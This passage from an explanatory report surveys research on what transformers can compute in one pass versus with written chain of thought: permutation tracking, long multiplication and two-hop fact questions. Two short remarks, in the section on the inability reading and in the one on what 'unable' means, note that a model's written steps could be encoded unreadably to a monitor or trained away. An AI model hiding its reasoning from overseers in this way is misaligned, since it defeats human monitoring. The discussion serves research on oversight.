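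Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes X and moves right. At cell 1 it writes Y and moves right again, and at cell 2 it writes Z and moves left. To take the next step, the transformer has to compute which symbol is now under the head, because no token records it. It first adds the moves +1, +1 and −1 to get +1, so the head is over cell 1. It then finds the latest earlier step at which the head was over cell 1, which is the second, and retrieves the symbol written there, Y. If there was no earlier visit, the cell still holds its initial symbol. The network then looks up the rule for the current state and symbol and writes the next token.

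Finding the right earlier step takes some care. Attention produces averages, because its weights add up to 1, so after i tokens the network has the head's position h only in the form h/i. Cell 3 appears as 3/6 after six tokens and as 3/12 after twelve, and a direct comparison would miss the match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a component they call the layer-norm hash. Layer normalization is a standard part of a transformer that centres a list of numbers on zero and rescales it to a fixed length. They apply it to the position together with 1/i, which the network can also compute:

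φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y), so that φ(h/i, 1/i) = φ(h, 1).

Rescaling removes the common factor 1/i. The pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/12, 1/12) both point in the same direction as (3, 1), so rescaling turns them into the same vector. The inner product of two rescaled vectors, which measures how well they line up, equals 1 only when the two head positions are the same. Attention can therefore pick out the steps when the head was over the right cell, and an extra term in the score favours the latest one.

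Li and colleagues use a different construction, in which each written token is the output of one gate in a circuit. The network's encoding of each position stores the next gate's type and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the network computes the gate's output and writes it as the next token. With T written tokens, a fixed-depth transformer can evaluate any circuit of T gates, however deep. They explain that writing a value out resets its depth to zero, as with the "740" in 37 × 24.

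Both proofs use somewhat idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that averages equally over the best-scoring positions and excludes the current position. They also assume a slightly more general form of layer normalization than models normally use. These assumptions matter only for the results about what a transformer can do, and the limits hold without them. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that ordinary attention can imitate most kinds of hard attention.

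### How firm the limits are

The argument that a single pass cannot do the five-object task assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, and a proof of that seems far away. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), nobody has proved that any explicit problem is beyond TC⁰ circuits deeper than a small constant, and researchers lack strong bounds even for depth three. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as fundamental and widely believed but unproven, and lists compositions of this kind among the natural candidates for showing it.

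AI systems have recently settled several old questions in the theory of computation, but not whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply. Researchers had long considered this a major step towards proving limits on computation, but Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles. He lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% as a result, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proof. None of this is direct evidence about TC⁰ and NC¹, but it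 shows that a standard conjecture can turn out false, which is a reason to keep the condition "if the classes differ" attached to the theorems.

Some results need no such condition. Li and colleagues proved that if precision stays fixed as the input length n grows, a transformer that writes no steps, or only about log n of them, can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can. Theorists have known since the 1980s that these circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A two-state automaton can solve this problem, so a fixed-precision transformer can too if it writes about n steps, which means that writing provably extends what it can compute. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, so fixed precision is arguably the more realistic assumption. But the theorem doesn't give the input length at which a particular model would fail.

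In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved another unconditional limit, which applies to networks with more precision. The task is to follow a chain of lookups, using the result from each table to find an entry in the next. They showed that, for any fixed L, a transformer with L layers can follow L lookups in a single pass only if its width, roughly the amount of information it holds at each position, grows as a power of the input length. With one more layer, a far smaller width is enough. A chain of thought also makes such problems far easier, since the model can write down the result of each lookup.

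They could prove this without settling whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ because the proof exploits a restriction in the transformers that chatbots use. These are decoders, in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that comparable limits for encoders, where every position can read every other, would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough. The unconditional theorem therefore covers the kind of network chatbots use, but its task is different from shuffling, and it too concerns inputs that grow while the number of layers stays the same.

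### Long lists and real models

If the conjecture holds, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations. But prompts have limited length, and the number of layers required grows very slowly with the length of the list.

The reason is that shuffles can be combined before they are applied. In the worked example, the first two combine into the single shuffle 2 3 4 5 1, and the last two into 2 4 1 5 3. The first combined shuffle produces B C D E A, and applying the second to that gives C E B A D, the right answer. Both pairs can be combined at the same time, so four shuffles take two rounds instead of four. Eight take three rounds, 1,024 take ten and about a million take twenty. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same pairwise combining, arranged as a balanced tree, to show that logarithmic depth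 is enough to find any arrangement along the way.

A transformer could follow this plan. In the first round, each position would combine its own shuffle with the one before it. In later rounds, it would combine its latest result with the result from two places back, then four, then eight. Each round needs attention to fetch one earlier result and a lookup in the table of 14,400 entries. If a round took three layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would allow 32 rounds, enough for about four billion shuffles, which is more than any prompt contains. For a model of that depth, the theorem on TC⁰ has no practical bearing on lists of ten or even ten thousand shuffles.

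But the doubling plan only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal say the same of their own constructions with written steps. Showing that a transformer could use a chain of thought to solve a problem does not mean that it will learn to. The negative results do carry over to trained models, because training cannot produce a function that no weights can compute. Trained models also fail at some tasks that a single pass could do in principle, such as multiplying long numbers.

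To see what training finds in practice, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on lists of five-object shuffles. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With one, even networks with few layers did well. The chain also supplies the right arrangement at every step during training. To test whether this extra information explained the improvement, the researchers trained other networks to produce each intermediate arrangement at the position of the matching shuffle, without feeding it back in. These networks did not solve the task well. Under the same training, networks with few layers could handle lists of reasonable length when the task was adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, which a shallow circuit can do. This is the pattern we would expect from the theory. On short lists, though,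 the doubling plan would fit into a handful of layers, so failures there probably reflect what training found rather than what the network could express.

He and colleagues varied the length of the list from 8 to 128, mostly with four-layer networks. Networks that wrote a chain solved the task at every length. Those without one did well on short lists but dropped to the ceiling on longer ones, and adding layers increased the length they could handle. The researchers also trained models to write a limited number of steps, and only those that wrote one step for every shuffle solved the task.

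They also ran a common test, erasing the chain before the answer in networks trained to use one. Accuracy fell to guessing on every kind of composition they tried, including those where a single pass could in principle do better than guess. The networks had evidently learned to rely on the chain even where they did not have to. A collapse in this test therefore shows that a particular trained model needs its chain, but not whether the task requires one.

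This affects how to interpret the larger models' results in the same study. When He and colleagues put the shuffling task into words, reasoning models with published weights also did no better than guessing without their chains, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the list grew. On the competition problems of MATH-500 and AIME, models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters scored 52 to 82 percentage points lower without the chain. But nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems, so the losses may reflect habits formed in training, a real limit on what one pass can do, or both.

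He and colleagues define the ceiling so that it applies only once the input is long enough, and how long that is may depend on the network's depth and size. Their theorem covers every transformer, but any one of them might still succeed in a single pass on shorter inputs, and the theorem does not establish how short those inputs must be. They sometimes state their conclusion more strongly than their definitions support, writing that on a task whose ceiling is no better than guessing, training "can never produce a model that keeps its accuracy without reasoning".

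### What this means for the inability reading

Theory supports the inability reading when it is applied to a given network and a whole family of problems. If the circuit classes differ, then for any transformer there are shuffle lists so long that its instant answers will be no better than guesses. Neither further training nor a better prompt would change that, as long as the same network still had to answer in a fixed number of passes. The default and set-up readings cannot explain this kind of failure.

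The theorems can almost never explain a single failure on a short question. No known result implies that a model of ordinary depth must get a list of eight shuffles wrong, or that Opus 4.5 had to fail on the arithmetic expressions it got wrong when it had to answer at once. The model may not have learned a method that fits into its layers, or the test may have interfered. A better way to look for a limit on sequential work is to lengthen the list and see where accuracy falls. A model that tracked one more shuffle per layer could handle lists roughly proportional in length to its depth, while one that had learned to combine shuffles in pairs could handle lists twice as long with every few extra layers. Too few long lists in the training data could also cause a sharp fall in accuracy, so researchers would still need to compare models of different depths.

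A transformer that fails on long lists in a single pass can succeed on them by writing one arrangement after another, so the theorems count against the broader claim that a model which fails in a single pass cannot do the task at all. Even when a model has to write its steps, a monitor may not be able to read them, because the proofs don't require the steps to be written in a readable form. A model could record each arrangement as an arbitrary number from 1 to 120, which would work equally well for the model but mean nothing to a person reading it.

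## Multiplying long numbers: possible in one pass, but rarely learned

Long multiplication is in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. The conditional limit on composing long lists of shuffles therefore doesn't apply to it, even though multiplication looks at least as demanding as tracking five shuffled objects, with many small steps and a carry from each column to the next. Models still failed at it for years when they answered without written steps.

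A circuit can multiply every pair of digits at once, then add the results, and adding many numbers is a form of counting. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* proves that a fixed-depth circuit can produce every written step of school long multiplication in parallel, including the carries. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, showed the same for transformers. If numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the numbers' length n, a fixed number of layers can multiply numbers of any length, provided the width grows in proportion to n². If precision stays fixed as n grows, no width that grows as a power of n is enough. This limit doesn't rule out four- or nine-digit multiplication.

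A long product takes several tokens, so a model that answers directly still gets one forward pass for each token of the answer, but it has no written intermediate steps to use.

### One product, column by column

Take 3,746 × 2,859 = 10,709,814. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Each column k of the answer then follows from

tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁, cₖ = tₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊tₖ / 10⌋,

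where tₖ is the column's total, cₖ the digit to write down and rₖ the carry.

| Column | Digit pairs | Sum of pairs | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6×9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 6×5, 4×9 | 66 | 5 | 71 | 1 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 6×8, 4×5, 7×9 | 131 | 7 | 138 | 8 | 13 |
| Thousands | 6×2, 4×8, 7×5, 3×9 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 9 | 11 |
| Ten thousands | 4×2, 7×8, 3×5 | 79 | 11 | 90 | 0 | 9 |
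| Hundred thousands | 7×2, 3×8 | 38 | 9 | 47 | 7 | 4 |
| Millions | 3×2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry supplies the leading 1. The digits at the two ends are easy to find, since the final 4 needs only 6 × 9, and rounding to 3.7 × 2.9 ≈ 10.7 gives the first three digits. The 9 in the thousands column is harder because it depends on the four pairs in its own column and, through the carries, on the six pairs to its right. A nearly correct carry doesn't help much. If a network computed the carry into the ten-thousands column as 10 instead of 11, that column would total 89 instead of 90, and the answer would contain 69 where it should contain 70.

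Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, found this pattern in a one-layer transformer they trained to multiply five-digit numbers. It always got the units digit right, and it got the leading digit right 91% of the time. Its accuracy on the six digits in the middle of the ten-digit answer was between 9.5% and 13.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

### The failures of 2023

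*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made multiplication a standard example of what language models could not do. ChatGPT solved 55% of three-digit by three-digit problems and GPT-4 solved 59%, and accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% with two digits in each number to 59% with three, 5% with four and 0% with five.

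Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering almost every size up to three digits by three digits. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Including the written steps in its training led to the same result. So did training it far beyond the point where its accuracy levelled off, which cost $50,000 for the version without steps. They concluded that transformers solve such tasks by matching pieces of problems they have seen, and might be "inherently limited" on complex tasks.

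The experiment does not fully support the conclusion. GPT-3's failure to extend its skill to numbers longer than those it had trained on is a real weakness, and writing out the steps did not fix it. But the researchers limited the length of the training numbers to fit their budget, and they did not test whether a transformer could learn five-digit multiplication from five-digit examples.

### Training with the steps, then removing them

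Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) did test that in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. Their method trains a network to internalise its chain of thought. They used GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and first trained it to write out the full working. All numbers were written backwards, with the units first, so the working for 12 × 34 is "8 4 + 0 6 3", meaning 48 + 360, and the answer is "8 0 4". They then deleted the first token of the working and continued training, so that the network had to produce the rest without it. They repeated this, deleting tokens from the left, until only the question and answer remained.

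For seven-digit numbers, the working was 148 tokens long, and the researchers removed eight tokens in each round of training. Results were worse when they removed sixteen at a time or started from the end of the working. The comparison below includes GPT-4, which received five solved examples in its prompt and no extra training.

| Model and method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
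| GPT-2 Small, trained on questions and answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps internalised | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, writing its steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, examples without steps | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, examples with steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

The internalised network has the same layers as the one in the top row, and it also writes nothing before its answer. It can't have memorised the products, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and it trained on 808,000. So a small, ordinary transformer can multiply nine-digit numbers directly, but ordinary training did not produce the weights to do it.

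The default reading may also partly explain GPT-4's scores. Shen and colleagues asked "What is", followed by the multiplication problem, so GPT-4 could have written out its working. It scored 5% on four-digit numbers, close to the 4% it scored when given examples that showed only the answer. Examples that showed the steps raised its score to 77%. When given only the question, GPT-4 probably answered immediately by default in most cases.

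Deng and colleagues' network could internalise part of the written working for eleven-digit multiplication, but its accuracy fell to zero when all of the working was removed. Shen and colleagues had already trained a network of the same 12-layer design to multiply eleven-digit numbers almost perfectly without any written steps in training, so the design's capacity does not explain the failure. They changed only how they wrote the problems. On five-digit numbers, accuracy was 1% with the usual format, 59% when they added zeros so that all numbers had the same length, and 100% when they also wrote the product backwards. Writing it backwards lets the network start with the units digit, which is easy, and use the digits it has already produced to work out the next. Qiu and colleagues also reached 99.9% on five-digit numbers by combining more layers, reversed answers and a larger share of easy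 examples. None of these three changes got above 1.6% by itself.

These networks may learn only a narrow skill. Qiu and colleagues found that a network trained only on products of two long numbers did badly when one factor had a single digit. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that as a transformer internalises more of its chain of thought, its accuracy falls on inputs sampled differently from its training data. The networks can still correctly multiply a vast number of pairs they never saw in training without writing out steps, but someone who requires a method that works at any length could say that none of them has learned multiplication.

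### What ordinary training misses

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the inner workings of a network trained by internalisation. They reduced the problem to multiplying four-digit numbers with a two-layer transformer trained from scratch. The network reached 100% accuracy with internalisation. When trained on questions and answers alone, it stayed below 1%, as did a 12-layer network.

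The successful network stores products of digits at positions in the question. Suppose it reads 3,746 × 2,859, with both numbers written backwards. When it reaches the 9, its first layer attends to the 7 and the 9 and stores their product at that position. At the 8, it stores 4 × 5 and 6 × 8. To produce the hundreds digit, the second layer collects these three products, along with others stored elsewhere that it needs for the carry. The researchers could also read off each column's total, tₖ, fairly accurately by fitting a simple formula to the network's internal activity. The same method worked much less well on the network with ordinary training.

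With ordinary training, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leading one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the other four digits, although they accounted for all the remaining error. To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues kept the two-layer network and the direct answers but added a training signal that rewarded the network for representing each column's total internally. The network then reached 99% accuracy without training on any written steps.

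A likely reason for the standstill is that partial progress on a middle digit does little to reduce the error. In the thousands column above, a network that has everything except 3 × 9 gets a total of 92 instead of 119, and writes 2 instead of 9. Training works by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each chosen to reduce the error. If getting three of the four products right barely reduces it, gradient descent has little information about which changes to make.

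Theorists have found the same gap in simpler problems. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves that gradient descent can fail to teach a transformer to tell whether most of a set of bits are 1, even though transformers can easily express this function. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes a conjecture that transformers can begin to learn a function only if, roughly speaking, it depends on a bounded number of input tokens. The units digit of a product always depends on two digits, but the middle digits depend on more as the numbers get longer. But *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that gradually removing the written steps during training lets a transformer learn to tell whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s.

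Zichao Wei's *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that distant digits matter only because researchers write numbers as strings and process them with transformers. Wei put the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a 321-parameter network that repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned the individual update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it. This is good evidence that each step of multiplication is simple. But the small network needed about as many rounds of updates as the numbers had bits, and it had every digit product from the start. It succeeded by taking many steps, as a model does when it writes, so the result doesn't show that multiplication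 should be easy for a model with a fixed number of layers.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, reasoning still made models much more accurate at multiplication. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested GPT-5 on multiplication and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 scored 14.2% with reasoning set to the minimum and 97.8% with it set to the maximum. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 20.2% without reasoning and 63.6% with it.

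Several newer models can multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models the same 1,000 multiplication problems, with ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only the number. Where possible, they also wrote the start of the reply themselves to prevent the model from writing out any working. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Kimi K2.5 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 71.8%, while GLM-4.7 scored only 31.5%.

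OpenAI does not let testers write the start of a model's reply, so for its models the researchers discarded answers that included working. This may have left the easier products. GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 98.5%. The skill doesn't closely follow general ability, since Llama 4 Maverick scored 77.0% despite being much weaker overall than GPT-5.2. But the providers run the models in different ways, and Baherwani and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a ranking.

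They also state that frontier models cannot compute five-digit products without a chain of thought. When models are free to write, they can compute much longer products. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right, up to nine digits by nine.

Misreading the question does not explain most of the remaining errors. Balter (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, presented the same multiplication problems as numerals, words, images and sound. Models recognised the numbers more than 99% of the time, even where they often multiplied them wrongly. They multiplied less accurately as the numbers gained digits, especially non-zero digits, which require more calculation. Part of the calculation sometimes succeeds even when the answer is wrong. According to *Close enough?* (2026), when some small models get a digit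 wrong, they usually still get right whether it is odd or even.

### What "unable" refers to

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) states that without a chain of thought, language models are "generally unable to solve multi-digit multiplication tasks". Whether that is true depends on whether "unable" means that models cannot do the multiplication in one pass or that they rarely learn to.

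The claim that a model cannot multiply long numbers directly can mean three things. It can mean that no setting of the architecture's weights would give the right products. For numbers of up to nine digits, this is false even of GPT-2 Small, because Deng and colleagues found weights that do. It can also mean that training does not produce such weights, but then one has to specify the training. The same network design got 1% of five-digit products right after ordinary training, 95% after internalisation, and 100% when Shen and colleagues changed the format. Finally, it can mean that a particular model cannot do it with its current weights. In this sense GPT-4 could not multiply five-digit numbers directly, and according to Baherwani and colleagues, neither could the frontier models of mid-2026.

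When a released model fails a test of long multiplication, that is evidence that this model cannot multiply numbers of that size when it answers directly. It is only weak evidence about the next model, since better training can remove the failure without any change of architecture. This also matters for monitoring, because a model that must write its steps today may no longer need to if its developer trains it to answer more briefly, as Deng and colleagues' method does on purpose.

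GPT-2 Small had the capacity to learn to multiply nine-digit numbers, but that doesn't mean it could already do so before this training. The training supplied hundreds of thousands of worked products, which contain the method, and changed the weights until the model carried it out. The 99% score after training therefore doesn't measure what the model could do with the earlier weights, which scored 0%. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the network that failed also showed little sign of the column totals that the successful one computed, so there is no reason to think it already had the skill.

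Changing the prompt is different because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, and it scored 0.0% on four-digit products with no examples and 90.6% with ten. They took the zero to mean that the model could not solve the task in that setting. But ten solved products could hardly teach four-digit multiplication. The examples do show the expected answer format, and this model tended to abandon the short format and write at length. The set-up therefore explains the zero better than an inability to multiply does.

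## Two-step questions about facts: a limit that moves with each generation of models

A multiplication problem includes all the information needed to solve it, but many other questions depend on facts that the model learned in training. Sometimes the model needs one of those facts to find another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gives the example of asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

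To answer the question "Which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death?", a model has to look up Tesla's age at death, 86, and then the element with that number, radon. Researchers call questions like this two-hop questions. They call the number 86, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, the bridge between the two look-ups.

A model that can reason in writing can write down "86" and read it back. If it must answer at once, one layer has to produce 86 and a later layer has to use it to find radon. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains how this could block the look-up of radon. Suppose layer 10 supplies the names of elements and layer 20 supplies Tesla's age at death. By the time the network has 86, it has already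 passed the layer that links 86 to radon, and it can't go back within the same pass.

If the network stored each fact in a random layer, two facts would be in the right order half the time, three one time in six, and four one time in 24. The odds improve if the network stores some facts in more than one place.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) supports this account. In the models it examines, such as Llama 3 8B, the lower layers found the bridge and the upper layers used it to find the answer. The researchers suspected that the models failed when the bridge was found too late, so they copied internal activity from a later layer into an earlier one. This often produced the right answer to a question the model had got wrong. The model evidently had the missing fact, but in layers that had already run by the time it found the bridge.

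*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines multi-step questions that Llama 3 and an older model, GPT-J, answered correctly. The researchers could sometimes read the final answer from an earlier layer than the bridge, the reverse of the expected order. The model may have linked the start of the question to the answer without going through the bridge.

### The gap in earlier models

Researchers usually measure this weakness by the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. The gap is the number of questions a model gets wrong even though it can answer both parts separately. If a model knows both facts for 60 of 100 questions and gets 24 of those 60 right when answering directly, the other 36 make up its gap. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic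 facts. It reports that the models consistently failed to combine facts they knew, and that making them larger did not close the gap. The 2025 study found the gap again in newer models, on tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested even simpler operations in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023). Their models could recall facts about a person, including numbers, but struggled to say whether a number was odd or even, or which of two people had the larger one. The models did well only if they wrote the facts out before answering and had been trained to do so.

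The models almost always failed when they had to search in the opposite direction and name the person with a given attribute, whatever the prompt, and writing did not help. A chain of thought can't use a fact the model can't retrieve, so the broad inability reading fits better here than it does for Tesla and radon. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their results also applied to GPT-4, and they called the weaknesses "inherent to language models".

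### Right answers that skip the bridge

A correct answer can be misleading, because a model can reach it without taking both steps. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many documents, and a model could answer correctly from that association without retrieving the year. It could also ignore her name and guess a country that often hosts the Olympics.

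Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out questions whose starting name and answer appear together in training text. They can also remove part of each question and drop the questions that the model still gets right. Neither check catches every case, because training collections are huge and most developers don't publish theirs. Balesni and colleagues conclude from earlier work that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success on two-step questions about real facts. They also cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-step reasoning alongside shortcuts.

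### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented the facts for their experiment so that a model could not have memorised the answers from earlier text. They made up 693 sets of three names. Each set names a person, that person's spouse, and the city where the spouse was born. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

They then trained four existing models on these facts: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The training data included both facts from every set, always in separate examples and in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, it also included the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once directly and once with the steps written out, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers left the two-step questions for the other 243 sets out of training and used them as the test.

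All four models recalled the individual facts well, and they were good at the new two-step questions when they could write out the spouse's name first. Their direct answers were no better than chance and showed no sign that the models had combined the facts. Throughout training, the two models with published weights gave the correct city about as little probability as a city picked at random from the other answers, so their wrong answers were not near misses.

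Layer order alone can't explain a complete failure, because about half of the pairs should have been in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 on the marriages and only the layers above them on the birthplaces. Direct answers stayed close to chance. The researchers also added a training signal that rewarded the network for representing the spouse's name internally while processing the question. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

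The same Llama model did better when it encountered the facts in other ways:

| Source of the two facts | Direct answers to two-step questions |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | At chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, stated in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one already known | About 20% correct |

The result for facts in the same document is the hardest to interpret. When Russ, Hay and Showing appear together, the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly and then answer without using the bridge, Hay.

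The last row is stronger evidence. The researchers trained Llama on only one new kind of fact at a time, for example that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about a real-world detail of that language, such as its release year or its creator. No training text linked Hassan-Virtanen to these details, so memorisation can't explain the correct answers. The 20% score is also more impressive given that the model could recall the real-world facts only about 65% of the time. Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can combine two facts without writing out their reasoning.

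They did not find out why one familiar fact makes such a difference, but they suspect the failures arise because the bridge has to play two roles. In training, the network learns to produce "Hay" as the answer to one question and to read "Hay" at the start of another, and the internal form that suits an answer may not work as the start of a look-up. Ordinary training text uses "Scala" in both roles many times, so the network may already have a way to get from one to the other. That would fit the results, but they did not test it.

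*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure in another controlled experiment. Its models recalled single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance on new two-step questions, and larger models did no better. The researchers blame pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, rather than a lack of capacity. The results across sizes suggest that more parameters alone won't help, but the researchers' explanation would be tested more directly by showing that the same network succeeds after different pretraining, which these results don't show.

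### Natural facts and newer models

Greenblatt's newer test uses only real facts that models have already learned. Most questions start with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. That number identifies something else, such as an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize in a given year. A further step can be to find the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born.

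Greenblatt chose facts that are rarely related, so memorised links between them should be uncommon. Each type of question has so many possible answers that always choosing the most likely one would score under 5%. Greenblatt also excluded phrases such as "the 17th US president", which are so closely tied to one name that recognising them hardly counts as a step. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-step questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge can explain very few of its failures when it answered without written reasoning.

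GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones directly. Two newer models did much better, especially when a count from 1 to 300 followed the question:

| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with count | Three steps | Three steps, with count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as counting. Neither method can put facts into a better order, because a later token can use a result only in layers above the one that produced it. Some of the failures must therefore have a cause other than the order of the facts. Perhaps a look-up sometimes fails, and the extra tokens give the network more chances to retrieve the fact. On questions with four steps, every model scored at or near chance.

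The Gemini scores are less certain than those for Claude. Because Gemini 3 Pro's thinking mode is always on, Greenblatt had to force direct answers and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. The service that ran the model might have hidden some reasoning. Greenblatt put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%, partly because the model still failed the four-step questions and replies were limited to 20 tokens.

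A related test suggests that the difficulty is doing the look-ups one after another. When the task was to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right. The network can retrieve both numbers at the same time and then add them. Naming the element whose atomic number equals such a sum requires one more look-up, which has to wait for the sum. On that task Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%, although it can name an element from its atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

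Opus 4.5 was far better at following a chain of facts when the prompt contained them than when it had to recall them from its weights. Greenblatt gave it a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. With the tables and the question repeated, it correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave three people's birth years and then matched each of three other people to one of the first three, for example by stating that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model had to complete a sentence about Bob's year of birth. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time.

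When the text stated a birth year outright, every model could repeat it at least 99% of the time. On the two-step version, nearly all of them stayed within five points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text. Each of these transformers was trained on a trillion tokens at a cost of about $100,000, so the skill had barely begun to appear even in the study's most expensive runs. These models are still small by current standards, and none had any training after pretraining. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn the skill and recommends including simple two-step examples early in pretraining.

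By September 2026 the limit had moved again. Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on 24 questions, many of them newly written, and told them to give the answer immediately. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. In one group of questions, the model had to find the inventor who gave his name to a capital's airport, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question longer by describing the capital less directly:

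| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

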